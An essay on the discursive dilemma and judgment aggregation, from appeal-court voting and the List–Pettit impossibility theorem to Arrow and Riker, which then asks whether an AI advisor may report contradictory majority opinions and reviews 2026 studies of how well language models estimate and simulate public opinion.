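# Whether collective incoherence is a defect in an AI advisor or only in an agent

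## How consistent people produce an inconsistent majority

The discursive dilemma is that a group's majority answers to logically related questions can contradict each other even though no member holds contradictory views. Legal scholars drew attention to the problem in the 1980s, in the votes of appeal courts. Philosophers and economists have since built a field around it, called judgment aggregation, which studies how a group's judgments can depend on those of its members. The problem now also matters for large language models, because people ask them for advice, and a model that follows the majority view on each question can give answers that cannot all be true.

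A proposition is a claim that a person can accept or reject, such as "factory farming is wrong". *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) calls a set of propositions consistent if they can all be true together, and the same test applies to a person's judgments. Issue-by-issue majority takes the majority view on each question separately, ignoring any logical links between the questions.

Consider an invented survey, the farming example, with three propositions:

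| Share of respondents | p: Causing animals serious pain for a minor benefit is wrong | r: Factory farming causes animals serious pain for a minor benefit | q: Factory farming is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | accept | accept | accept |
| 33% | accept | reject | reject |
| 33% | reject | accept | reject |
| Majority | accept (67%) | accept (67%) | reject (66%) |

Anyone who accepts both p and r has to accept q. The people in the top row accept all three. Those in the next row accept the principle but deny that factory farming falls under it, perhaps because they think cheap food is more than a minor benefit. The remaining 33% agree about what factory farming does and reject the principle. Nobody has made a mistake in logic, but the majority accepts p, accepts r and rejects q. This is possible because only 34% of people belong to both of the 67% majorities that accept p and r.

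It takes at least three linked propositions to produce an inconsistent majority. No consistent person can accept all of p, r and not-q, so each person accepts at most two, and support for the three can total at most 200%. That is enough for three majorities (here 67 + 67 + 66). With a direct contradiction such as q and not-q, each person accepts at most one, so support totals at most 100%, which is too little for two majorities. List gives the general condition: majorities can contradict one another whenever the questions contain a "minimally inconsistent" set of three or more propositions, meaning that they cannot all be true, but dropping any one makes the rest consistent. This condition is easy to meet. In *Paradoxes*, an online introduction to the field, an expert panel meets it with three claims: that carbon emissions exceed some threshold, that emissions above the threshold will bring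 two degrees of warming, and that the two degrees of warming will come.

### From appeal courts to the discursive dilemma

Kornhauser and Sager (1986), in *Unpacking the Court*, imagined a criminal appeal before three judges. The defendant appeals on two grounds, a coerced confession and discriminatory jury selection. Judge A accepts one ground, Judge B accepts the other, and Judge C accepts neither. Two of the three judges would therefore reverse the conviction, but on each ground taken alone two of the three side against the defendant. Kornhauser and Sager, both law professors, felt the pull of both outcomes. Keeping someone in prison when two of three judges think the trial was defective struck them as unfair. On the other hand, voting ground by ground might keep the law on confessions and the law on juries each in good order. (They did not call the result inconsistent. In their usage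 a court is consistent if it decides like cases alike, which it will do as long as each judge does. What a panel of individually coherent judges can lack is coherence, a body of decisions that follows from one set of principles.)

The standard illustration is a contract case in which the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge accepts both points, another finds a contract but no breach, and the third finds a breach but no valid contract. A majority finds a contract, a majority finds a breach, and a majority finds no liability. In their table of the case in *The Many as One*, Kornhauser and Sager (2004) entered "Y / N" for the court's view of liability. A real court must rule one way or the other, and in *The One and the Many*, Kornhauser and Sager (1993) suggested that the judges take a "metavote" on which voting method to use. The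 name "doctrinal paradox" comes from a 1992 article by Kornhauser, although List notes that Vacca had published a similar example in 1921.

Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, extended the problem beyond the courts and renamed it. He preferred "discursive" because the problem needs no legal doctrine, only a group that tries to base its judgments on reasons, and "dilemma" because the group faces two unattractive options rather than a paradox. In his example, the workers who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for protection against electrocution. They agree to do so if and only if the danger is serious and the protection would work. A majority accepts each of these conditions, but a majority also opposes the sacrifice. The group can vote on the conditions and accept the sacrifice they imply, which most members oppose, or it can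 vote on the sacrifice alone and contradict the majority's views on the conditions.

In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) strengthened the example by adding a further premise, that the workers can bear the loss of pay. Each of the three premises now has the support of two of the three workers, but all three workers oppose the sacrifice. A group that followed its majorities on the premises would make a sacrifice that none of its members supports.

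The focus had changed along with the name. Kornhauser and Sager were concerned with two voting procedures that give different results. List points out that the majority judgments also contradict one another, whether or not anyone has labelled some of them premises and another the conclusion. A respondent in the farming example could just as well start from the conviction that factory farming is acceptable, add the principle p, and infer that r is false.

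### The impossibility theorem

Majority voting is only one way to turn many people's judgments into a single set, and one might hope that some cleverer rule would avoid the trouble. List and Pettit proved that a large family of rules cannot. They put three conditions on the rule:

- Universal domain: the rule must work for every possible combination of individual judgments, provided that each person's own judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
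- Anonymity: the result stays the same if people swap their sets of judgments, so nobody's judgments have special weight.
- Systematicity: the collective judgment on a proposition depends only on what individuals think about that proposition, and it depends on their views in the same way for every proposition.

The group's judgments must meet the same standard as each individual's. They must be complete (the group accepts each proposition in question or its negation), consistent, and deductively closed (the group accepts any proposition in question that follows from those it already accepts). List and Pettit proved that no rule satisfies all of these conditions once the questions include two independent propositions and their conjunction.

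In a group of three, one person might accept both p and r, another only p, and the third only r. Each of the propositions p, r and "not both p and r" then has two supporters. Anonymity and systematicity require the group to treat equally supported propositions alike, so it must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept their negations (not-p, not-r and "both p and r"), which also contradict one another.

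The argument doesn't depend on majority voting. Rules that require a special majority, or even unanimity, also meet the three conditions, and unanimity avoids contradiction only by leaving most questions open. Every procedure that restores consistency gives up at least one of the demands. List and Pettit call universal domain "scarcely contestable" and systematicity more controversial, and this seems right, because a court has an obvious reason to let its finding on liability depend on its findings about the contract and the breach. Dropping anonymity alone helps very little. For questions with the structure of the farming example, List reports a theorem he proved with Franz Dietrich showing that the only remaining rules either copy one fixed person's judgments or reverse them all.

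### How common contradictory majorities are

An impossibility theorem shows that some patterns of opinion produce an inconsistent majority, but not how often those patterns occur. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) calls the paradox's practical importance unclear and cites List's work as the only earlier study of its likelihood known at the time.

List (2001), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, took a conclusion that holds if and only if two premises do. He assumed that each person, independently of the others, has a fixed chance of accepting both premises, only the first, only the second, or neither, and calculated how probable a contradictory majority is in groups of different sizes:

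| Chance of accepting both / first only / second only / neither | 3 people | 51 people | 1,501 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 9% | 25% | 25% |
| 26 / 25 / 25 / 24 | 10% | 31% | 61% |
| 24 / 27 / 25 / 24 | 10% | 24% | 17% |
| 55 / 20 / 20 / 5 | 13% | 24% | under 1% |
| 33 / 33 / 33 / 1 | 22% | 98% | almost 100% |

The bottom row is close to the farming example. Luck matters a good deal in a committee, but in a large population the actual shares settle near the expected ones. The probability of a contradiction then approaches 100% if more than half of the people accept each premise but fewer than half accept both, and it approaches zero if either premise lacks a majority or more than half accept both. The 25% in the top row is a special case that no longer holds if opinion tilts even slightly. The important figure in a national survey is therefore how many people accept both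 premises.

Two majorities of 67% can overlap in anywhere from 34% to 67% of the population. The farming example uses the minimum overlap, but the contradiction doesn't require it. Suppose people accept q only if they accept both p and r, and that accepting p is statistically independent of accepting r. Then about 45% accept both, and 55% still reject q. A modest positive correlation between the two views (about 0.23) would raise the overlap to one half, and any stronger correlation would remove the contradiction. Opinions about animals are plausibly correlated to some degree, so the example shows only that the contradiction is possible.

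List also considered premises that have right answers, which each person is better than chance at finding. If both premises are true, and each person gets each premise right with a probability above 50% but below about 71% (the square root of one half), a large group is almost certain to contradict itself. This happens because most people get each premise right but fewer than half get both right. The threshold rises with the number of premises, to about 87% for five and 93% for ten, so long arguments are riskier than short ones. If any premise is false, the probability of contradiction approaches zero as the group grows. These results assume that a person's errors on different premises are independent, and List presents them as a first step. His evidence from actual votes is thin. On three related environmental measures in a 1990 Californian referendum, fewer than 6% of sampled voters had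 endorsed the combination that won. This could have produced a contradiction if a further conclusion had depended on that combination, but none did.

In *Inconsistent belief aggregation in diverse and polarised groups*, Kopecky and Betz (2024) used simulations to study larger sets of questions. Each group had 51 agents with views on 20 propositions linked by a web of arguments, and each agent's views were consistent with every argument. They measured diversity by sorting the agents into clusters of similar opinion and using an index of how likely two randomly chosen agents were to come from different clusters. Issue-by-issue majorities were consistent 95% of the time in the lowest quarter of that scale and 29% of the time in the highest.

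Polarisation affected the risk differently. Strongly polarised groups, which come close to two opposed camps, had consistent majorities 79% of the time, while moderately polarised groups had them in only 28% to 30% of runs. According to Kopecky and Betz, a large camp settles the majority view on many questions at once, and because its members are consistent, the views they share are consistent too. More arguments did not help diverse groups, and made contradiction more likely in the most diverse ones. Kopecky and Betz built their groups to cover the whole range of diversity and polarisation evenly, so the percentages give the risk at a given level of disagreement, not the share of real groups that contradict themselves.

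One pattern of disagreement also guarantees a consistent majority. Suppose people can be lined up from left to right so that, for every proposition, those who accept it all stand on one side of those who reject it. If the number of people is odd, List and Pettit explain, the majority agrees with the person in the middle on every question, and that person is consistent. The farming example cannot satisfy this condition. If the people who accept only p stand on the left and those who accept only r stand on the right, the supporters of q are in the middle with opponents on both sides. Any other order splits up the supporters of p or of r.

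### The question for a model that gives advice

A polling company could publish the farming figures without error, because most respondents do accept p, most accept r and most reject q. But a person who asserted p, r and not-q would be wrong about at least one of them. List and Pettit hold that organised groups must also avoid such inconsistency if they are to pursue purposes rationally. They describe a political party whose members vote in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending, and who must decide in September whether to cut spending elsewhere. The party cannot treat the September vote as a fresh question, because its earlier commitments bear on the answer.

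A language model can report what most people think, as the polling company does. It can also tell someone, in its own voice, what is true or what is wrong. If its answers follow the majority on each issue, they can contradict each other as the majority's opinions do. Someone deciding what to eat who asks it about p on Monday, r on Tuesday and q on Wednesday would get three answers that each have majority support but cannot all be right. People disagree about whether this is a fault in the model or only an accurate picture of a divided public. The answer depends on whether an advisor should meet the standard for a poll or the standard for an agent.

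## Opinion summaries and the attitudes of an organised group

In *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, List (2014) distinguishes what the public thinks from what the Supreme Court thinks, although people talk about both as though they were the same kind of fact. His distinction explains why one might expect consistency from the court but not from the public.

### Three kinds of collective attitude

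An aggregate attitude summarises what the individual members of a population think, using a rule such as taking the majority view or the average. A poll result is one example. The population need not act together or think of itself as a group. List mentions a generation, whose members may share nothing but a date of birth. A population's aggregate attitudes do not directly affect what it does, although a government may act on a poll, or a constitution may make a vote binding. These attitudes can be consistent but need not be.

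A common attitude is one that every member of a group holds, believes the others hold, believes the others believe everyone holds, and so on. Such attitudes help people coordinate. For instance, a banknote has value because people commonly believe it does. Common attitudes are consistent as long as the members are, because every member holds all of them. This is true even if the members do not form a group agent.

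A corporate attitude belongs to a group that is an agent in its own right. List defines an agent as any system that has goals, has beliefs about its environment, and can act on those goals in line with those beliefs. Courts, companies, universities and states can qualify, and so in principle could a sophisticated robot, but the people who happen to be in Times Square do not qualify as a group. An organisation's beliefs are the internal states that guide its actions as beliefs do. Boards or committees usually form them, and the members need not share them. A state can act through its intelligence services on beliefs about matters that most of its citizens have never considered.

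Corporate attitudes must be broadly consistent, partly because an agent needs this to act well. List adds that without some degree of rationality there is no reason to call a group an agent. He allows for local lapses, as we do with people. But a crowd in a stampede is no agent at all, rather than one that reasons badly, so nobody should expect rational attitudes from it. We presume that a human being is an agent, but anyone who claims that a group is one has to show it.

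### Why a corporate attitude depends on linked questions

A pollster who wants to know whether the majority in the farming example accepts q (factory farming is wrong) needs only the answers to q. If the 33% who accept the principle p but deny that factory farming falls under it came to reject p, support for p would drop from 67% to 34%. Nobody's view of q would have changed, so the majority's view of q wouldn't have changed either.

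Now suppose that the respondents are members of a food cooperative that must decide whether to sell factory-farmed meat. They agree to vote on p and r, and to treat factory farming as wrong if and only if both pass. Both pass at first, so the cooperative holds that factory farming is wrong, although 66% of its members disagree. After the same change of mind, p fails, and the cooperative now holds that factory farming is not wrong, even though no member has changed their view of q.

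List calls the pollster's case "propositionwise" dependence and the cooperative's "holistic" dependence. Because of the impossibility theorem, a group agent generally needs holistic dependence for its judgments to be complete and consistent.

If a pollster rather than a cooperative derives q from the majorities for p and r, it is less clear what to call the result. List doubts that it is still an aggregate attitude. He suggests that it may be a corrected version of one, or what the group might rationally endorse if it were an agent. This seems right, since a newspaper that used the farming figures to report that "the public thinks factory farming is wrong" would misdescribe two thirds of the respondents.

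### The case for exempting polls

List tolerates inconsistent polls because the demand for consistency applies only to the attitudes of a single subject, and a poll sample is not a single subject.

The conclusion requires that the demand apply only to single subjects, and there is a good case that it does. A person who believes p, r and not-q can correct the mistake by giving up one of the three. In the farming survey, neither the respondents nor the pollster has such a mistake to correct.

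Prediction markets seem to be a counterexample, because a market is not a single subject either, but its prices tend to obey the laws of probability. People in these markets trade bets that pay $1 if some event happens and nothing if it doesn't, as they did in the Iowa market for the 2012 US presidential election. Someone who gave Obama a 60% chance and was indifferent to risk would pay up to 60 cents for a bet on him, so List interprets the market price as the participants' aggregate degree of belief.

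Suppose a bet on some proposition costs 60 cents and a bet on its negation costs 30. A trader can buy both for 90 cents and be sure to collect $1. If the two together cost $1.10, a trader can sell both and pay out only $1. Traders will keep making these trades until the prices add up to $1, just as one person's probabilities for a proposition and its negation should add up to 1. List calls this coherence "a mere byproduct of market incentives" and says that rationality does not require it of the market.

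We can check this by asking who is at fault before the prices settle. A single bookmaker who sold both bets, at 60 and 30 cents, would take in 90 cents and certainly pay out $1, and we could fairly blame her beliefs. In a market, the sellers may be two different people. One thinks the event is 55% likely and gladly sells the bet on it for 60 cents. The other thinks it is 75% likely and gladly sells the bet against it for 30. Between them they are sure to lose 10 cents, but each has coherent beliefs and expects a profit. So the market supports the argument for exempting polls, because prices that would reveal an error in one person's beliefs can also come from two people who merely disagree.

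The purpose of the summary complicates this. List notes that people compile aggregate attitudes either to describe opinion or to extract information from it. Someone who consults the market to find out how likely the event is, and gets 60% from one bet and 70% from the other, knows that at least one of the prices is misleading. That person has a reason to want coherence, even though the market has no obligation to provide it. Trading would not remove the contradiction in the farming example, because bets need a proposition whose truth people can later verify, and no future event will settle whether factory farming is wrong.

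### Arrow, Buchanan and Riker

Economists had been arguing about collective rationality since 1950, though about preferences rather than judgments. Arrow (1950), in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, described three voters who must choose among disarmament, cold war and hot war. The first ranks them in that order, the second ranks them cold war, hot war, disarmament, and the third ranks them hot war, disarmament, cold war. Two of the three voters prefer disarmament to cold war, two prefer cold war to hot war, and two prefer hot war to disarmament, so the majority preference is circular. This is the discursive dilemma again, with the three comparisons, such as "disarmament is better than cold war", as the linked propositions.

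Arrow asked whether any method of combining preferences could avoid such cycles. He assumed that society's preferences must satisfy the same two axioms as a rational individual's. Any two options must be comparable, and if x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x must be at least as good as z. His theorem, in the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives it, concerns choices among three or more options. No method that always yields such an ordering can also meet four further conditions:

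- It works for every combination of individual rankings.
- It ranks one option above another whenever everyone does.
- It has no dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail.
- It ranks any two options by looking only at how individuals rank those two.

James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow had attributed to society a property that only individuals can have. He wrote that voting rests on "the philosophy of individualism which presumes no social utility" (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2017). Buchanan and Tullock (1962) gave the reasoning at more length in *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*. They argued that only individuals choose, and that a group decision is the result of applying an agreed rule to their separate choices. They saw no reason to expect these results to be orderly, or to think order would be desirable. The philosopher Robert Nozick also denied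 that societies choose, and according to The New York Review of Books, Amartya Sen devoted much of *Rationality and Freedom* to answering such criticisms.

Buchanan's objection is close to List's defence of inconsistent polls, but it is harder to sustain because it covers decisions as well as opinions, and a legislature has to act. In the 1963 edition of his book, Arrow argued that a collective choice should not depend on the path taken to it, a later defence that does not rely on treating society as a rational person. In his own example, if the three voters first compare disarmament with cold war, and then compare the winner with hot war, they end up with hot war. If they begin by comparing cold war with hot war, they end up with disarmament. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore decide the outcome.

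Buchanan could accept this reason to avoid cycles without believing in a collective mind. The economist Charles Plott later found that path independence requires less than Arrow's full ordering, since it is enough for strict preference to be transitive even if indifference is not. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Allan Gibbard showed that relaxing the requirement this way, while keeping Arrow's other conditions, leaves only rules under which some set of people can impose anything they all strictly prefer and each of them has a veto. The argument from paths does not apply to a poll, because its respondents are not choosing anything together.

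The political scientist William Riker drew a more radical conclusion in *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), which by Mackie's account came close to orthodoxy. Riker argued against populism, which he defined, according to the Cato Institute's *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless*, as the belief that government should carry out the will of the people and that people are free when their wishes are law. Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, finds two arguments in Riker. The first is that Arrow's theorem shows there is no general will. The second is that once a society has chosen its decision rule, voters can manipulate the result, for example by backing their second choice to keep out their third. Riker thought such manipulation was frequent but impossible to identify, so no result could be trusted to mean anything. He concluded that populism fails "not because it is morally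 wrong, but merely because it is empty", in a passage that Bryan Caplan quotes in *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy*.

List agrees with part of this. There is no fact about what a group thinks in aggregate until someone picks a rule. By simple majority, the farming respondents reject q. If only majorities of at least two thirds count, they have no view on q, because 66% falls just short. Both summaries are still meaningful. A country's "typical" income also depends on whether one uses the mean or the median, and both are informative to a reader who knows which it is. To conclude that votes mean nothing, Riker needs to show that cycles and manipulation pervade politics. Ingham (2013) writes that Riker's critics have mainly attacked this factual premise, and that Gerry Mackie has done so in the most detail.

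### Treating the people as an agent

Those who do regard a people as an agent can reply that Buchanan and Riker were describing an unorganised people. List counts states among the clearest cases of group agents, and some theories of international relations model them as single actors. A people with a constitution, a legislature and courts can pass a law or sign a treaty, and others can hold it to the treaty. On this view, its will is whatever those institutions settle on rather than a hidden fact that a vote uncovers, so a cycle in the votes doesn't prove that it has no will. Ingham argues for a related conclusion, that the difficulties with Rousseau's model of direct democracy support a republican theory of democracy rather than Riker's liberalism.

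I think the reply succeeds against Buchanan's general claim.

 

Buchanan and Tullock saw no basis for collective goals without "some organic conception of the social group", but List's definition requires only a structure that forms beliefs and goals and acts on them. Polls are exempt from the same standard because survey respondents have no procedure for turning their answers into a plan, but anyone who acts on the results is still subject to it. In a binding referendum, for example, the same majorities help determine what the state does, and the state then has to reconcile them with its other commitments.

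### Contradictory majorities and contradictory people

The exemption also does not protect an individual respondent who accepts p and r but rejects q, because that respondent is a single subject. Real polls can contain both kinds of contradiction, and readers can seldom tell from the headline percentages which is present.

Public spending is a good example. Jain (2026), in *One policy that unites liberals and conservatives*, reports three surveys of Americans that the magazine *The Argument* ran between February and April 2026. On average, respondents described themselves as slightly conservative on economics, yet large majorities wanted the government to spend more on Social Security (the federal pension programme), healthcare and education. These positions are in tension but do not strictly contradict each other, since a person can call themselves conservative without wanting lower total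 spending, and can want more for pensions and less for something else. Among self-described economic conservatives, 56% wanted more spending on Social Security, so the tension is not simply between conservatives and a separate group of people who like the programme.

The conflict would be sharper if most people wanted total spending to fall but also wanted more for every programme. Imagine that pensions, health and schools make up the whole budget, and that the public consists of three equal groups who want the following changes, in billions of dollars:

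| Share of respondents | Pensions | Health | Schools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | +5 | +5 | −20 | −10 |
| One third | +5 | −20 | +5 | −10 |
| One third | −20 | +5 | +5 | −10 |
| Majority | more (67%) | more (67%) | more (67%) | less (100%) |

The majority's positions contradict one another, even though each respondent's plan is consistent. A pollster would report exactly the same percentages for a public in which two thirds of people ask for more spending on all three programmes and a lower total, while everyone else asks for less on everything. In that public, two thirds of respondents contradict themselves, unlike anyone in the table.

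To tell the two publics apart, an analyst has to count how many people gave the impossible combination, which requires each person's answers to all the questions. Separate results for each question are not enough. The Economist/YouGov (2026), for example, asked 1,469 registered voters about government spending and reported each area, including defence, veterans and education, in a separate table. Such tables show how popular each item is, but not how many people want all of them.

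To reveal a contradiction, a survey must also ask the same people what they want for the total and for each programme, and the programmes must cover the whole budget. Otherwise someone who wants more for most programmes could still plan to save money on the rest. Asking for amounts would help, because "more" and "less" don't show how much. It would also help to show respondents any impossible combination of answers they gave and let them revise it, since some will have misread a question or answered carelessly. Jain's figure for economic conservatives is a start because it pairs two answers from the same person, but those answers are a political label and a view on a single programme, and neither shows how much that person wants the government to spend in total.

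## What a report of public opinion must get right

The majority in the farming survey accepts that causing animals serious pain for a minor benefit is wrong and that factory farming does this, but rejects the claim that factory farming is wrong. These views contradict one another, but a report can include all three without contradicting itself as long as it attributes each one to "most respondents".

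### Attributed reports and verdicts

"Most people think that p" is an attributed report, which identifies who holds the view, while "p" on its own is the speaker's own verdict. Anyone who accepts p and r has to accept q. But someone who accepts that most people think p and that most people think r does not have to accept that most people think q, since as few as 34% of people may belong to both majorities.

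Similarly, a report of one person's contradictory beliefs can be consistent. Someone can say "My uncle thinks the shop never opens at weekends and that it opens on Sundays" without contradicting themselves.

People often leave out the attribution and expect listeners to supply it. An atheist who tells a visitor that it is wrong to work on Sundays in this village may mean only that the villagers condemn it. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), the philosopher R. M. Hare called this kind of use an "inverted commas" use of a moral word, since in writing the atheist could put "wrong" in quotation marks. Hare had to explain such uses because he thought that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong accepts a prescription against doing it, and the atheist may accept none.

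The legal philosopher Joseph Raz discussed a related kind of statement in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), which he later called a detached statement. In his example, a meat-eater at a dinner party tells a vegetarian friend not to eat a dish because it contains meat. The speaker is telling his friend what vegetarianism requires, though he doesn't himself believe that the meat is a reason to avoid the dish. A lawyer can likewise explain what the law requires without approving of it.

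Raz's diner does more than report his friend's opinion, because she may have no view about this dish until he combines her principle with a fact about the ingredients and tells her what follows. He can do this because her principles are consistent. Nobody can do this for the majority in the farming survey, because its views on any two of the questions rule out its view on the third. So a language model can report each majority opinion separately, but it can't work out what "the majority's principles" require until it sets one of them aside.

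### Checking figures for linked questions

The public may contradict itself without fault, but the factual claims in a report about the public must all be true at once. This limits the figures it can give for linked questions.

In the farming example, a consistent person who rejects q must also reject p or r. Only 33% reject p and 33% reject r, so at most 66% can consistently reject q. The remaining 34%, at least, have to accept it. In general, if everyone answers all three questions and nobody contradicts themselves:

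share(q) ≥ share(p) + share(r) − 1

Suppose that, according to a report, 67% of respondents accept p, 67% accept r and only 20% accept q. Then 80% reject q, 14 points more than is possible if every respondent is consistent. Either the report is wrong, or at least 14% of respondents contradict themselves by accepting p and r but rejecting q.

With 67% support for each of p and r, there are three possibilities:

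| Reported share accepting q | What it means |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | No majority rejects q, so the majorities do not contradict one another |
| 34% to just under 50% | A discursive dilemma, which can arise even if every respondent is consistent |
| Under 34% | Some respondents contradict themselves, or the report contains an error |

The middle range shrinks as support for p and r grows. If 80% accept each of them, at least 60% of consistent respondents must accept q, so a majority against q would indicate confused respondents or bad data. Once the shares for p and r add up to 150%, a genuine discursive dilemma is impossible. The test is weaker for longer arguments, because each extra premise lowers the minimum support for the conclusion by the share of people who don't accept that premise. With three premises at 67% support each, the minimum is only 1%.

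The test can show that a report is impossible, but a report can pass even if many respondents are inconsistent. If 40% accept q, for example, an analyst still has to count how many people gave the inconsistent combination of answers. A person who accepts p and r but has no view on q has failed to draw the conclusion, but hasn't denied it. When some people answer "don't know", the analyst should therefore compare the share who reject q with the sum of the share who don't accept p and the share who don't accept r.

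It also matters whether the same people answered all three questions. If they did, the limit holds exactly within a sample of any size. If a pollster asks a different 1,000 people each question, chance alone could produce a shortfall of about five points, but is very unlikely to produce one of 14.

Figures for groups have to fit together as well. The share of all adults who hold a view must equal the average of the shares among men and women, weighted by their numbers. A real survey meets this requirement because the same interviews produce both the total and the parts. A language model may produce each figure separately. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) calls the requirement structural consistency and finds that GPT-4 and three Llama 3.1 models violated it.

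Li and colleagues had the models answer a 2020 survey question about abortion law as if they were respondents, and varied how much detail they gave about each respondent. When the descriptions covered sex, race, education and religion, GPT-4's most common answer across all 395 combinations was that the law should allow abortion only after rape or incest or to save the woman's life. With less detailed descriptions, or none, its most common answer was that a woman should always be able to choose. The two results can't both describe the American public. About half of the real respondents chose the more permissive answer. The models did better on immigration, but Li and colleagues attribute this to the models giving almost everyone the same answer. All four models are now old.

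### How accurately models estimate opinion

A report can pass all of these checks and still be far from the truth. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, measured the accuracy of sixteen current models in a convenient unit. A model is worth 20 respondents if its estimates are as accurate, on average, as a poll of 20 randomly chosen people. Each model received a description of a population, a question and the possible answers, and estimated what percentage would choose each one. None of the models could search the web. On 961 questions from seven established survey programmes, the results were:

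| Source of the estimate | Worth in respondents |
|---|---|
| The same share for every answer | 4 |
| Five small open models | 6 to 8 |
| Another population's real answer to the same question | 10 |
| Best model (Claude Fable 5.2) | 23 |
| All sixteen models combined | 25 |

The models might have seen some of these results in training. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on 21 questions from the US General Social Survey, which researchers cite constantly, and memorization is a likely explanation. Bang and colleagues therefore added 250 questions from polls conducted in October and November 2026, after training had ended for all the models. The models were worth 7 to 49 respondents on these questions. The new polls came mostly from the United States and Western Europe, where every model does better. On three of the older collections, including the African and Latin American surveys,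 even the best model was worth only 13 to 17 respondents.

A poll of 23 people has a typical error of about 10 percentage points on a question that splits the public 60 to 40, and a poll of 49 has an error of about 7. Much smaller errors would spoil the test for linked questions. Suppose a model put p and r five points too high in the farming example and q five points too low. It would report 72%, 72% and 29%. If everyone were consistent, at least 44% would have to accept q, so the figures would imply that 15% of the public contradict themselves when nobody does. A shortfall in a model's own estimates is therefore weak evidence that the public contradicts itself, but a good reason to look for a real survey.

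Real data improve a model's estimates of public opinion much more than asking a second model does. When the best model in the study missed by more than five points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. On a set of weekly American polls, Claude Fable 5.2's unaided estimates were worth 31 respondents, and combining them with those of all twelve other available models added only 1.5. Showing it the real results for half of a survey's questions raised the worth of its estimates on the other half to about 50 respondents. Bang and colleagues explain that a model tends to make similar errors on related questions, so a known answer to one shows roughly how far to correct another. For questions that the pollster had asked a few weeks earlier, the old result alone was worth 286 respondents, while the models' unaided estimates were worth 18 to 86. A model should look up a recent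 poll, if there is one, before saying what most people think.

Coarser claims, such as which of two groups is more likely to hold a view, are easier to get right. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) trained an open model on more than 12 million published results for groups in about 40 European countries. On survey families it had seen in training, the model correctly identified the direction of differences between groups 84% of the time, compared with 77% for a conventional statistical model. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 did about as well without the special training, and better on new questions.

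In these tests a model states what share of people hold a view, which is close to an attributed report. Researchers can also ask a model to play many respondents, one at a time, and then count the answers. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, compared the two methods on 59 questions about economics from the Pew Research Center. They used three pairs of open models, each consisting of a "base" model, which has learned only to continue text, and a version that its developer has trained further to act as an assistant. Their measure of error is the share of answers that would have to move to another option to match the real survey. For the largest pair:

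| Model | Stating the shares | Playing respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Base version | 22% | 27% |
| Assistant version | 19% | 43% |

Giving every option the same share produces an error of 27%. The assistant did better than that when it described the public and much worse when it impersonated the public. The pattern held except that the smallest assistant was slightly worse than its base model at stating shares. Claude Opus 4.6, which Grief-Albert and colleagues tested only on stating shares, had an error of 14%.

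The influential study *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) compared language models' answers to survey questions with the opinions of 60 groups of Americans. It showed whose views the models' own answers resembled, but not how accurately the models would describe public opinion if asked, which is a separate skill.

### When a simulated public is too coherent

Correct shares for each question don't show which opinions the same people hold. In the farming example, whether the majority contradicts itself depends on the overlap between p and r. A model that simulates individual respondents should capture this overlap, because each simulated person answers every question. But several studies from 2026 suggest that models get the way opinions combine wrong in a consistent direction.

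Bang, Kim and Min (2026), who also worked on the respondent measure, compared simulated survey answers with real ones in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. They gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real participants in three American surveys. Opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' healthcare, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated in the simulations as among people, and party allegiance explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation. GPT-6.1 Sol, the only leading commercial model tested, produced the most extreme figures, but it gave all of a persona's answers at once, which may have made them more consistent.

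*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) matched 14,000 simulated respondents one to one with real people in 28 European countries and compared their answers to 15 questions about attitudes. If all 15 answers rose and fell together, they would vary along a single dimension, and if they were unrelated, along 15. The real answers varied along nearly ten dimensions and the simulated ones along about five. Both models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, tended to give the typical answer for someone of the respondent's background. Their answers correlated at 0.55 to 0.59 with the estimated average for people of that description, but below 0.3 with the answers of the actual person. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with 28 models and 52 questions from the 2024 General Social Survey.

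This bias can make a discursive dilemma disappear. Suppose again that people in the farming example accept q only if they accept both p and r. If the correlation between accepting p and accepting r is 0.15, about 48% accept both, and the majority rejects q. Now suppose that a simulation gets both 67% figures right but doubles the correlation to 0.30. About 52% of the simulated people accept both, so the majority accepts q, and a researcher who relied on the simulation would wrongly report that the public's views are coherent. Doubling is a realistic assumption. For questions on the same topic, Bang, Kim and Min found simulated correlations 1.2 to 2.4 times as strong as those in the human data on the two surveys where they could measure this.

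Individual simulated people may also be too logical. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) used an experiment that asked people how strongly they would believe a claim if 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of scientists agreed with it. About 48% of the human participants lowered their belief at some point as agreement rose, but no simulated participant did with any of the nine models. If real respondents contradict themselves and simulated ones do not, the simulation will fail where the lower bound is most informative. For example, no collection of consistent simulated people can reproduce a survey result of 67%, 67% and 20%.

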